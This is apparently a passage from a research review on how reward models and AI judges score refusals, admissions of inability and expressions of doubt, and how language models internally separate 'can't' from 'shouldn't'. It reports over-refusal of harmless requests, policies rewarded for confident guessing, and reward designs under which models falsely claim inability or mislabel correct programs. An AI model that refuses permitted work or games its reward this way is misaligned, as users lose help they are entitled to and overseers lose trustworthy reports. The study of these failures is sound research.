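Another of their tests comes closer to measuring an unprompted preference. The prompt describes a situation and what a person wants, without stating any moral rule, and the two replies describe a decent and an indecent way of getting it. For instance, Jerry is late for work and can't find his toothbrush, so he can buy a new one or use his partner's. Both acts are feasible, so feasibility can't explain the choice, and the five reward models scored the decent act higher in 88% to 95% of cases. However, the replies also describe the consequences. Jerry gets a compliment on his teeth if he buys a toothbrush, and his partner throws him out if he uses the one that isn't his. Some of the accuracy may therefore come from the models scoring good outcomes higher, whatever the act.

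Prompt format also affects judgments of relevance. When one reward model scored continuations of a text without an instruction to continue it, the model preferred an irrelevant sentence to a coherent but stereotyped one in 56% of pairs, compared with about 13% when the instruction was included. Batch size can also affect results. Scoring the same texts in batches of a different size changed between 2% and 20% of the choices in a test where the two replies differed only in a pronoun and the words that agree with it. A test about phones that changes only a few words would need repeated runs to rule out this kind of noise.

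*Reward Auditor* (2025) also finds that reward models are fragile on safety questions. It tested them on inputs altered in ways that occur in real use, and nearly all showed a high risk of failure. The problem was much more visible on questions from RewardBench 2 than on those from RM-Bench. A reward model that fails one version of the phone test may therefore be failing because of details in that version rather than because of phones, and a model that passes may still fail another version.

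### Honest admissions of inability

The instructions that developers give to AI judges offer another clue to how an honest "I can't" will be scored. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trains models to stop refusing harmless requests. For those requests, the reward is the average of an ordinary reward model's score and GPT-5-mini's verdict on whether the reply is a refusal. The judge's instructions give both "I'm sorry, I can't do that", which is about ability, and "I'm not allowed to answer that question", which is about permission, as examples of refusals, so the verdict lowers the reward equally for either reply.

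That does no damage if the assistant can fulfil every harmless request in the training data. If the condolence call is among them, "I can't make phone calls" will probably count as a refusal and "I've just phoned her" will not. The ordinary reward model, the openly available Skywork-Reward-V2, may not correct the mistake. It gets 97% of the safety items in RewardBench 2 right, but Land and Bikel found that it also matched 78% of the labels they had identified as wrong in such benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. They suspect that its training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers tuned it to them.

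*WildReward* (2026), which builds reward models from real conversations, has a similar gap. An AI judge first decides whether the assistant refused, treating "I am unable to" as one sign of refusal. It then counts a refusal as correct if the request was harmful and as a mistake if it was safe. There is no separate category for an honest answer to the condolence request, so the judge would count one as a mistake. The OpenAI rules that Mu and colleagues describe have the same gap.

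Judges also disagree about whether a refusal should give its reason. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) instructs judges to credit a brief safety explanation when comparing refusals of dangerous requests, while OpenAI's rules ranked refusals with no explanation higher. The two sets of instructions would probably rank "I can't help with that" and "I won't help with that, because someone could get hurt" differently. Combining labels from both would teach the reward model very little about whether to give reasons.

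Sometimes a judge prefers a refusal to a made-up answer. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes an AI judge that compared four attempts at a harmless task involving files, giving each attempt one point for a win and half a point for a tie. The attempt that used the files scored 2.5, a refusal scored 2, and two answers that ignored the files scored 1 and 0.5. The paper presents this as excessive caution, because the task was harmless and feasible. If the files had been missing, ranking the refusal above the invented answers would have been right. This is only one example, but it shows that a judge doesn't have to favour the reply that sounds most helpful.

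A label can also reward a misplaced admission of inability. In one RewardBench item that Land and Bikel list as mislabelled, the user asks the assistant to play a climber at the top of Everest and describe the view. The preferred reply begins by explaining that an AI has no emotions, while the rejected reply plays the part, which a chatbot can do.

Admitting ignorance raises a related problem. Suppose the user asks what time the funeral starts and the assistant isn't sure. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" some score a. If the assistant has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. Guessing therefore pays whenever

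p > (1 + a)/2.

If "I don't know" gets a score a of 0, the assistant should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong. If a judge lowers a to −0.6, the threshold falls to 0.2, and an assistant that is 30% sure of a funeral's time scores better by stating it, even though the user may then miss the funeral.

None of the studies in this section measures how much reward models penalize expressions of doubt. There is reason to expect a penalty, since human labellers may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Researchers could measure it by scoring both right and wrong answers with and without an expression of doubt. Adding doubt should raise the score of a wrong answer and lower the score of a well-established one. If it lowers both scores, the model has learned to reward a confident tone.

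## How language models represent the two reasons for declining

Scoring replies with and without an expression of doubt can reveal a penalty for doubt, but it can't show whether the reward model had the information to score them better. Researchers have to look inside the network to find that out. Most have studied chatbots rather than reward models, but their findings are still relevant because developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and it may inherit that model's internal distinctions. If the language model already represents inability ("I have no phone") differently from moral refusal ("I won't frighten her"), a modest number of labels might teach the reward model to score the two differently. But training on preferences changes the network, so researchers would have to test whether each reward model still represents the two differently.

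### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a few dozen layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. Llama 3 8B, one of the models discussed below, uses lists of 4,096 numbers. To study refusals, researchers usually take the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model starts its reply.

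A *direction* is the average difference in activations between two sets of prompts. Suppose each prompt's activations were a list of only two numbers, and the averages were (0, 0) for ordinary requests, (5, 2) for requests that the assistant can't fulfil, and (5, −2) for requests that it shouldn't fulfil. Then (5, 2) and (5, −2) would be the directions from ordinary requests to the two kinds of refusal. Both directions have the same first number, but the second is positive for one and negative for the other.

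*Cosine similarity* measures how closely two directions agree. Multiply the matching numbers, add the results, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

(5 × 5 + 2 × (−2)) / (√29 × √29) = 21/29, or about 0.72.

A cosine similarity of 1 means two directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. Two random directions, each described by thousands of numbers, nearly always have a similarity close to 0.

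A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. It usually computes a weighted sum of the activations and predicts one category if the sum exceeds a threshold. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that probes are kept this simple because a more complex classifier might construct a distinction that the model itself doesn't represent explicitly. Even a successful simple probe shows only that the information is present. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) calls whether the model uses that information "a separate question".

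The difference is easy to see in a reward model, because the output layer is usually another weighted sum. Suppose the averages in the example came from the end of the assistant's reply, and the output layer gave the two numbers weights of 0.4 and 0. Both kinds of refusal would add 2 points to the score, even though a probe could separate them perfectly using the second number. With weights of 0.4 and 0.5, "can't" would add 3 points and "shouldn't" would add 1.

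### Matched requests

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) make the closest comparison of the two reasons in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They built 213 sets of four similar prompts. Each set has one prompt that a chatbot should decline because nobody could know the answer, and one that it should decline for safety, privacy or policy reasons. Each of these has a control, a slightly edited version that the chatbot should answer. In their worked example, the user asks how to find a phone number.

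| Whose number the user wants | What the chatbot should do |
|---|---|
| A character in an invented novel | Decline, because there is no such number |
| A named neighbour in the user's building | Decline, to protect the neighbour's privacy |
| The Library of Congress | Answer (control for the character) |
| The building's management office | Answer (control for the neighbour) |

The knowledge-based refusals are a kind of abstention. The chatbot declines because it lacks an answer, so the study doesn't cover cases where it lacks a tool, like the missing phone.

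Son and colleagues tested six models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B, and a version of each that they trained further on both kinds of refusal. They kept only the sets of prompts where all six models declined both prompts they should decline and answered both controls. This filter doesn't check whether the models gave the right reason for declining. It also excludes sets that any model got wrong, so the results describe clear cases.

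For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues subtracted the activations for the controls from those for the declined prompts and averaged the differences. At the layer where the two resulting directions agreed most, their cosine similarity ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 across the six models. Two newer models gave 0.72 and 0.78. They also split each direction into a shared part, with a length of 0.92 to 0.95, and a distinctive part, with a length of 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths can be calculated from the cosine, so they add no evidence. In the toy example, a cosine of 0.72 gives lengths of 5/√29, or 0.93, for the shared part and 2/√29, or 0.37, for the distinctive part.

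Subtracting the controls is the better way to check whether the prompts' similar wording explains the agreement, since it removes most of the effect of wording. Son and colleagues argue that wording is not the explanation because the activations for the two declined prompts are less alike than those for the two controls (0.90 against 0.94 in Llama). But if wording were responsible, we would also expect the controls to be at least as alike as the declined prompts.

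Both kinds of declined prompt can still differ from their controls in the same way. In the phone example, both declined prompts ask about an individual and both controls ask about an organisation. The instructions for generating controls recommended public institutions in both cases, so part of the shared direction may represent private people as opposed to public bodies. That can't be all it represents, because in the final layer of the retrained Llama it makes words like "sorry" and "regret" more likely and words like "yes" and "sure" less likely. A second collection of 125 matched examples, based on a different dataset, also gave a similarity of 0.76 in one of the newer models.

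### Safety probes transfer better than knowledge probes

Son and colleagues next trained probes to tell declined prompts from their controls and tested each probe on both kinds of refusal. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Accuracy in the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based refusals | Knowledge-based refusals | 0.95–0.96 |
| Safety-based refusals | Safety-based refusals | 0.82–0.86 |
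| Safety-based refusals | Knowledge-based refusals | 0.80–0.86 |
| Knowledge-based refusals | Safety-based refusals | 0.58–0.63 |

They suggest that the gap arises because safety refusals rely mostly on the shared part of the representation, while knowledge refusals depend more on a part specific to them.

A simpler explanation is that prompts about invented things may lie further from their controls. Suppose the knowledge refusals in the toy example averaged (10, 4) instead of (5, 2), and that each probe uses the average difference as its weights.

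1. The knowledge probe gives knowledge refusals 10 × 10 + 4 × 4 = 116 and controls 0, so it puts its boundary at 58. Safety refusals get 10 × 5 + 4 × (−2) = 42, and the probe misses them.
2. The safety probe gives safety refusals 29 and controls 0, so it puts its boundary at 14.5. Knowledge refusals get 5 × 10 + (−2) × 4 = 42, and the probe catches them.

Only the safety probe transfers, even though the cosine is still 0.72. This would also fit the knowledge probes being more accurate on their own prompts. Checking whether the knowledge probe *ranks* safety refusals above their controls, wherever the boundary lies, would help decide between the two explanations.

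### The reason appears late

Son and colleagues describe refusal as having two steps, in which the model first commits to declining and then specifies why. To locate the second step, they took the distinctive part of the final layer's knowledge direction and measured the projection of each kind of refusal onto it in every layer. Both projections stayed near zero through most of the network. In the last layers, the projection became positive for knowledge refusals and negative for safety refusals.

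The opposite signs in the final layer are guaranteed, because the two distinctive parts are defined as negatives of each other, like the 2 and −2 in the example. The timing of the separation is more informative, and it stayed late when Son and colleagues took the reference direction from other layers. But activations usually grow in later layers, and the measure doesn't adjust for this, so it may exaggerate how suddenly the reasons separate. The words associated with each side make sense. They include "based" and "presently" for knowledge, and "legal", "illegal" and "privacy" for safety.

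Another of their probes was trained to distinguish the two kinds of declined prompt directly. It scored only about 0.11 higher than a version trained on shuffled labels, on a scale where the largest possible gain is about 0.5. A probe for whether the model would decline at all scored about 0.45 higher than its shuffled version. Just before they reply, these models therefore represent whether they will decline much more clearly than why. A reward model may have an easier task because it also receives the reply as input, and the reply may state the reason.

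### How training on one reason affects the other

Son and colleagues retrained models on several schedules and compared them. The order of training made a large difference to the models' behaviour. The table shows how often each model refused harmless requests that sound dangerous, and how many trivia questions it answered correctly.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, knowledge training first | Harmless requests refused, safety training first | Trivia correct, knowledge training first | Trivia correct, safety training first |
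|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 15% | 75% | 57% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 | 18% | 66% | 45% | 41% |
| Gemma 2 | 32% | 84% | 67% | 44% |

Son and colleagues suggest that when safety training comes first, it suppresses responses in general before the model learns to be selective about what it knows. The models may also retain their most recent training best. The safety data were designed to discourage needless refusals, so training on them last would preserve that effect.

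Training on only one kind of refusal also affected the other. After safety training alone, Llama declined 32% of the trivia questions, up from 17%, and the other two models also declined more of them. After knowledge training alone, Llama refused 60% of the harmless requests, up from 26%. Qwen also refused more, but Gemma's refusal rate fell from 83% to 69%.

These results are the study's best evidence that training a model on what it can't do affects how it handles what it shouldn't do, and vice versa. The probes would not have predicted all of these results. Knowledge probes transferred poorly to safety refusals, yet knowledge training changed how often all three models refused harmless requests. The gap in probe transfer was also nearly the same for both training orders, although Llama refused about five times as many harmless requests under one order as under the other.

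### Eleven kinds of request

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* makes a wider comparison and appears to find less in common between refusals. It calculates a direction for each of 11 categories of request in Gemma 2 9B by subtracting the average activations for 32 harmless prompts from the average for 32 prompts that the model should decline. Similarities between categories are typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions form two clusters, one for safety and content policy and the other for missing capabilities and for requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer. Directions from different samples of the same category have average similarities of at least 0.95, so the small samples don't explain the differences between categories. Subject matter alone doesn't explain them either, because each category covers many topics.

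The most relevant category is "unsupported", which contains requests the assistant has no means of fulfilling, such as transcribing audio. The table shows how closely its direction matches those of some other categories.

| Compared with unsupported requests | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Requests with no determinate answer | 0.80 |
| Safety prompts from the same dataset, CoCoNot | 0.69 |
| Incomplete requests | 0.63 |
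| Requests that treat the assistant as human | 0.62 |
| Requests for help with crimes, from SorryBench | 0.48 |
| Safety prompts from another dataset, WildGuardMix | 0.30 |

The similarity between "can't" and "shouldn't" is therefore 0.69 when CoCoNot's safety prompts represent "shouldn't" and 0.30 when WildGuardMix's do. The choice of harmless prompts probably accounts for much of this gap, because they come from WildGuardMix for nearly all the categories. Subtracting them from WildGuardMix's own safety prompts removes the dataset's general style, but subtracting them from CoCoNot prompts leaves in any difference in style between the two datasets. Both CoCoNot directions contain that difference, which makes them look more alike.

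Using the same pool of harmless prompts for many categories also raises the similarities between them. Suppose the averages for unsupported, harmful and harmless requests were all equally far from one another. They would form an equilateral triangle, and the lines from the harmless corner to the other two would meet at 60 degrees, giving a cosine of 0.5. We would therefore expect a similarity of 0.5 if two categories had no more in common with each other than with harmless requests. With separate matched controls, as in Son and colleagues' study, unrelated directions would have a similarity near 0. The two studies' figures aren't on the same scale, and Son and colleagues' 0.70 to 0.79 is stronger evidence of a shared component than the numerical gap suggests.

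Differences between the models explain little of the gap, because both studies include Gemma 2 9B, for which Son and colleagues found a similarity of 0.71. But they reported the layer with the highest similarity, whereas the 11-category study used a fixed layer. The categories also differ, and "unsupported" is closer to the missing-phone case than the invented-character case is. The studies agree on the main point that the two reasons for declining overlap inside a chatbot but are not the same.

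### Harm and the rest of morality

A direction for safety refusals may not represent permissibility. For example, helping a user break a promise to a widow may be wrong, but chatbots don't usually refuse to help with that kind of harm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) investigates which moral information refusals depend on in four open models.

The main test used OLMo 3 and 42 pairs of matched requests. Reblitz-Richardson replaced progressively larger parts of the moral content in one request's activations with the corresponding parts from its partner, and measured the effect on the model's decision to refuse and on its moral judgment. Larger swaps changed moral judgment more, but they affected refusal no more than swapping a single direction for harm did. About three quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral content. In Llama,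 however, refusal depended on broad moral content, and the results for Qwen were unclear.

The directions for deciding whether to refuse and for judging an act right or wrong were also nearly unrelated, with similarities of 0.10 in OLMo, 0.08 in Llama and 0.32 in Qwen. The activations at that position vary in only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, so unrelated directions will often have a similarity of around 0.1 by chance. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the lowest values as active separation, but it is safer to say that the test detected no link.

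Which model a reward model is built from may therefore matter. In OLMo, moral content formed during pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and largely survived later training. The refusal direction was mostly new, with a similarity of only 0.16 to its closest counterpart in the pretrained model. A reward model built from a pretrained model would start with moral distinctions but little of the chatbot's mechanism for refusing, while one built from a chatbot could inherit both. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that moral content emerges in pretraining, and that it lies along several distinct directions rather than a single scale of harm. If so, a reward model might need to learn separate weights for cruelty and betrayal.

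### Not knowing, or recognising a type of question

A model may abstain because it recognises a type of question rather than because it detects that it doesn't know the answer. Kazei asked small models 784 factual questions. The smallest, Qwen3 1.7B, answered 235 correctly, answered 402 incorrectly and abstained on 147. All 147 abstentions were on questions about events after its training data ended. On obscure older questions, it was wrong about two thirds of the time and never abstained.

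Kazei then trained probes on the models' activations to predict whether a model would abstain or give a wrong answer, and compared them with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, subject and expected difficulty. The probe beat the best of these classifiers by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B, so the activations contained information beyond those features. For Llama 3.2 3B the margin was 2.2 points, within the normal variation between test runs.

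This kind of comparison would be a useful addition to Son and colleagues' study. Shuffling the labels rules out luck, but not a probe that detects invented names. A reward model that relied on such cues might accept "I don't know" about last week's news but penalise the same answer about an equally unknown fact about a 1968 film.

### Improbable, impossible and inconceivable

Other researchers have studied whether language models distinguish possible events from impossible ones, without looking at refusals. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 phrases with four endings each. They asked 149 people to classify the completed phrases and another 50 to rate how likely each event was. The table gives one phrase as an example, with averages for all 70.

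| "Baking a cake inside..." | Category | People who chose that category | Mean likelihood, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| an oven | Probable | 96% | 92.2 |
| an airfryer | Improbable | 55% | 45.6 |
| a freezer | Impossible | 63% | 5.0 |
| a sigh | Inconceivable | 83% | 4.2 |

People rated impossible and inconceivable events almost equally likely but could usually tell them apart. Five language models, with 124 million to 70 billion parameters, gave the endings progressively lower probabilities from the top of the table to the bottom. This held after Hu and colleagues accounted for how common each ending was. A baseline that only counted word sequences did not separate the categories.

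Probability can also mislead. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found conditions under which every model they tested did worse than chance. For instance, the models assigned a higher probability to a brake giving a car a parking ticket than to an explorer giving it one. A brake is more closely related to cars, but it can't issue tickets.

*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used Hu and colleagues' phrases to calculate directions between the categories in models' activations, then tested the directions on three other datasets. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions matched or outperformed sentence probability, even on pairs like the brake and the explorer. They also helped predict how people judge borderline cases. Everyone in one study said a person could stay awake for five hours, 53% said five days was possible,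 and 5% said five years was. Predictions based on the directions in Gemma 2 9B were 94%, 67% and 25%, while those based on sentence probability were about 60% for all three.

Lepori and colleagues found that the distinction between improbable and impossible emerged last, whether they compared early and late training, shallow and deep layers, or small and large models. Young children also struggle with this distinction.

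These directions concern what can happen in the world, not what a particular agent can do. "Someone phoned the widow" describes an ordinary event, so a model could classify it correctly without accounting for the assistant's lack of a phone. To study feasibility, researchers would have to keep the act the same and vary the agent and its tools.

Neither study includes immoral acts, and no published work appears to have added them to the four categories. A simple experiment would be to pair each immoral act in Phillips and Cushman's stories with an innocent act that people consider equally likely, and compare where the two fall between improbable and impossible. If the immoral acts fell consistently closer to impossible, the model would resemble people judging in a hurry, who also tend to treat immoral acts as impossible.

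### Checking a reward model directly

Tanwar and Atanasova found neurons that reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness share, but that study didn't separate the two reasons for declining. Researchers could look for the separation in three steps:

1. Give the reward model the same reply, such as "I can't do that", after requests that are impossible but innocent and after requests that are possible but wrong. Calculate the average difference between the two sets of activations at the end of the reply.
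2. Train a probe on half of the requests and test it on the other half, to see whether the activations distinguish the two reasons. A classifier that sees only the wording should provide the baseline.
3. Multiply the difference from the first step by the output layer's weights and add the results. If the output layer is a weighted sum, this gives exactly how many points the difference adds to the score.

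A successful probe combined with a contribution near zero would mean that the reward model represents the distinction but doesn't use it. A large contribution would still need careful interpretation, because scores for different prompts aren't comparable and the reward model may give higher scores after one kind of request. Repeating the calculation with "I won't do that" and subtracting one result from the other would remove any part of the scores that depends only on the request. Running the first two steps on the language model before and after preference training would show whether the reward model inherited the distinction, strengthened it or lost it.

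## Training data and rewards that separate the two judgments

Preference training can strengthen or weaken the distinction between being unable to act ("I have no phone") and refusing on moral grounds ("I won't frighten her"). Developers influence this through the examples they choose, the behaviour they reward and the number of scores they train the reward model to produce. Researchers have tried parts of this, but nearly always for a related purpose such as safety or factual accuracy.

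### Examples that pull the two reasons apart

In the earlier toy calculation, declining a request gained *a* points if the act was impossible and *b* points if it was wrong, and always lost *h* points, the value of giving users what they ask for. The table applies this calculation to all four requests about the widow.

| Request | Infeasible? | Wrong? | Advantage of declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condolence letter | No | No | −h |
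| Condolence call, no phone | Yes | No | a − h |
| Threatening letter | No | Yes | b − h |
| Threatening call, no phone | Yes | Yes | a + b − h |

Data with only condolence letters and threatening calls determines h and the sum a + b, but not a and b separately. Adding condolence calls determines a, because their advantage exceeds that of condolence letters by a. Adding threatening letters determines b in the same way.

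This argument assumes that judges add the two reasons together, which they may not do. Suppose they prefer declining in 27% of comparisons for the condolence letter and 88% for each of the other three requests. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the advantages are −1, 2, 2 and 2, so h is 1 and both a and b are 3. Addition would give the threatening call an advantage of 5 and a preference rate of 99%. The rate is instead 88%, which means that these judges needed only one good reason to decline. A dataset therefore needs all four kinds of request, because only the threatening call can show how the reasons combine.

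The training data also needs enough examples of each kind. If judges prefer declining 88% of the time, the standard error of the estimated advantage is about 0.3 with 100 labels and about 1 with 10. Ten thousand threatening calls can't make up for a shortage of condolence calls, because they only make the estimate of the sum more precise.

To teach a reward model which reason the assistant should give for declining, the training data needs pairs in which both replies decline but give different reasons. Comparing replies that decline with replies that comply doesn't teach this.

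| Request | Phone tool | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condolence letter | No | The letter | "I can't write letters" |
| Condolence call | No | "I have no phone, but you could say this to her" | "I've just phoned her" |
| Condolence call | No | "I have no phone" | "I won't do that, because it would be wrong" |
| Condolence call | Yes | Makes the call and reports it | "I have no phone" |
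| Threatening letter | No | "I won't write that" | "I can't write letters" |
| Threatening call | No | "I won't help to frighten her" | "I have no phone" |
| Threatening call | Yes | "I won't help to frighten her" | Makes the call |

Adding the phone makes both calls feasible, but it changes the preferred reply only for the condolence call. Some letter requests should also come with a phone, and some call requests with a useless tool such as a calculator. Otherwise the reward model could learn to favour compliance whenever it sees a list of tools. The acts need to vary as well, or the model may learn the distinction only for phones.

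The innocent requests are as necessary in the training data as the threats. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that after safety training, models often reject benign or borderline requests along with toxic ones.

This design is a proposal, and no published study appears to have trained a reward model on all of it. Son and colleagues' 213 matched sets come close, but they contain no request that is both infeasible and wrong. CoCoNot sorts requests by the reason for not complying, and developers could add the missing combinations to it. They would also have to rewrite many of the replies in existing datasets. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* quotes one, "I am not a lawyer, and I cannot provide legal advice", which could mean that the assistant lacks the knowledge or lacks permission.

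### Two questions for annotators

Annotators could answer two questions about each request before they compare the replies:

1. With the tools listed, could the assistant do what the user asks?
2. Suppose it could. Would doing it be morally wrong?

The feasibility question and the moral question each need a "not applicable" option. Annotators would use it for the feasibility question when the user only wants an opinion, and for the moral question when the user asks for a letter that is both under fifty words and over a hundred. Some annotators may choose it to save effort, so some items should have known answers to detect this. Annotators would still say which reply is better overall, since training the reward model requires that label too.

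*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that separate questions help. The researchers asked crowdworkers to rank replies once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and compared the results with a single overall ranking of the same kind of reply. Annotators agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% on the overall question. When researchers inspected a tenth of the labels, they approved at least 90% of the separate ones and under 80% of the overall ones.

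If every pair has a right answer and annotators err independently, 61.65% agreement means that each annotator is right about 74% of the time, and 69.00% means about 81%. The real gain in accuracy may be smaller, because some of the disagreement on the overall question was probably not error. Two people can agree about how helpful and how harmful a reply is and still weigh the two differently. Feasibility might show a bigger gain than helpfulness or harmfulness, since annotators can look up whether the assistant has a phone, but nobody seems to have measured it.

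Collecting separate labels for the two judgments can be expensive. Dai and colleagues paid crowdworkers roughly 7 to 9 dollars an hour and describe the financial costs of such work as substantial. But a program can often answer the feasibility question from the list of tools. The moral answer shouldn't change when the phone is available, so developers could pay for it once and copy it to both versions of the request. They should still have people label both versions of a sample of requests, because copying the answer would hide any cases where annotators judge the threat differently once the phone is available.

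### Training on the reason without the refusal

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested what models learn from the two parts of a typical refusal, a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and an explanation, for instance that counterfeiting money is illegal. They had a large language model rewrite the refusals to 256 harmful requests in several forms, changing as little else as possible. Then they fine-tuned four pretrained models on one form at a time, always mixed with 1,024 ordinary instructions.

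The table shows the share of requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered in two tests. The harmless requests, such as how to blow up a balloon, only sound dangerous.

| Form of the refusals in training | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then reason | 39%, 41% | 2%, 2% |
| Stock sentence only | 48%, 44% | 3%, 2% |
| Reason, then stock sentence | 60%, 54% | 2%, 4% |
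| Reason only | 71%, 60% | 2%, 6% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 80%, 72% | 4%, 5% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44%, 46% | 2%, 4% |

Dropping the stock sentence cut false refusals sharply, but compliance with harmful requests rose from 2% to 6% in one of the tests. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern, with a rise from 0% to 6% in that test. On four collections of requests designed to get round safety training, however, models trained on the reason alone did about as well as those trained on both the reason and the stock sentence.

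Surprisingly, "Thank you for asking!" in the last row of the table did almost as much damage as the stock refusal, even though it refuses nothing. The problem is therefore less the word "can't" than opening every reply to a dangerous request the same way, which lets a model pick the opening from a word like "shoot" without using the rest of the question. Using fifteen different refusal sentences instead of one raised the share of harmless requests answered to 55% in both tests, but still did worse than using none. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, also blame repeated templates for false refusals. They found that safety data had less than a quarter as much variety in two-word sequences as ordinary instruction data.

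Kim and Kim tested the link to particular words by adding the stock sentence only to the 51 or so examples containing a chosen keyword. When the keyword was "shoot", the share of harmless questions about shooting that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. Choosing other keywords left that share unchanged or slightly higher. The result for "money" was less clear, because the share of harmless money questions answered fell from 60% to 42% whichever other keyword was chosen, and to 36% when the keyword was "money".

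All the refusals in this study were about safety, and the models learned by imitation, without a reward model. Still, the study suggests that each reply in the crossed dataset should name the requested act and the specific obstacle or objection, so that no stock reply fits both requests. Examples are "I have no phone line, so I can't place this call" and "a call meant to frighten her would be cruel." The reply should still include the refusal, because a user who asks for a call needs to know that none took place. Putting the refusal after the reason kept much of the benefit.

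### Rewards for admitting ignorance

A reward model or an automatic check can also pay a policy directly for saying "I don't know". The size of the payment determines when it is worth saying. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and an error earns −λ. If the policy has a probability p of being right:

1. Answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average.
2. Abstaining earns 0.
3. So abstaining is better when p is below λ/(1 + λ).

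The threshold is 0.5 when λ is 1 and about 0.91 when λ is 10. An error about the time of a funeral should carry a larger penalty than an error in a pub quiz, and the developer uses λ to set how much larger.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, first told 11 leading models about the penalty without training them on it. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even when a wrong answer lost them 100 points, although they were wrong often enough that never answering would have scored better. Training with the penalty worked much better. On logic puzzles, a small model trained with no penalty answered wrongly about 15% of the time. With the penalty λ at 1, it answered wrongly less than 2% of the time and abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, but with λ at 20 it abstained on everything.

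The trade-off was less severe on mathematics problems. Raising λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model then abstained on 34% of the problems.

The threshold describes an ideal policy, which training may not find. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) fixed the penalty for an error at 1 and varied the reward for "I don't know" on multiple-choice medical questions. The smaller of their two models, Granite, went from never abstaining at a reward of −0.5 to always abstaining at 0.3. The larger one, Qwen, abstained on 41% of questions at 0.3. The lack of abstention at −0.5 is expected, since the threshold there is 0.25 and blind guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. But at 0.3 an ideal policy would still answer any question on which it was more than 65% sure, and Granite was presumably that sure of some questions.

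In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied rewards that give a fixed amount b for a verdict nobody checks, such as "I don't know", and an amount r for an answer that passes a check. Training on one question also changes the model's behaviour on others, so a reward that favours abstaining on average can lead the model to abstain on questions it could have answered. Their rule of thumb is that the model keeps attempting answers if pr/b is above 1, where p is its average success rate before training. None of their runs with pr/b above 1 collapsed, while most of those well below 1 did.

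Jha and colleagues' results roughly fit this rule. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change how the answers compare, and it makes an error worth 0, a correct answer worth 2, and "I don't know" worth 1 plus its original reward.

| Model and payment for "I don't know" | pr/b | Questions on which it abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Granite, −0.25 | 1.25 | 7% |
| Granite, 0 | 0.94 | 78% |
| Granite, 0.3 | 0.72 | 100% |
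| Qwen, 0.3 | 1.04 | 41% |

Too large a reward for the verdict that needs proof can also lead models to give that verdict when it is wrong. Bottman and Oblomkov trained models to judge whether programs were correct, and rewarded them for finding a bug only if they could demonstrate it. When that reward was high enough to put pr/b at 3, two models labeled about half of the correct programs buggy.

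The reward for the assistant without a phone should depend on whether its excuse is true. A program can check "I have no phone" against the list of tools, whereas "I don't know" is hard to verify. If the reward model accepted the excuse without a check, the policy would learn to claim inability whenever a task looked hard.

### Rewarding the right explanation

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards a model for identifying what information is missing as well as for abstaining. The training questions include mathematics problems with a necessary fact removed.

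| Reply | Question has an answer | Question has no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | Not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", with a wrong explanation or none | −1 | 0.3 |

A second language model judges whether the explanation matches a reference. The policy earns one further point for correct formatting in every case.

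They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on worked examples, then trained it with this reward. On their main test, it abstained on 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, and correctly explained the gap on 55.1%, up from 0.6%. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, scored 52.2% and 46.5%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, though the model wrongly answered "I don't know" to 20.4% of them, slightly more than before. Removing the penalty for such mistakes raised that rate to 36.2%.

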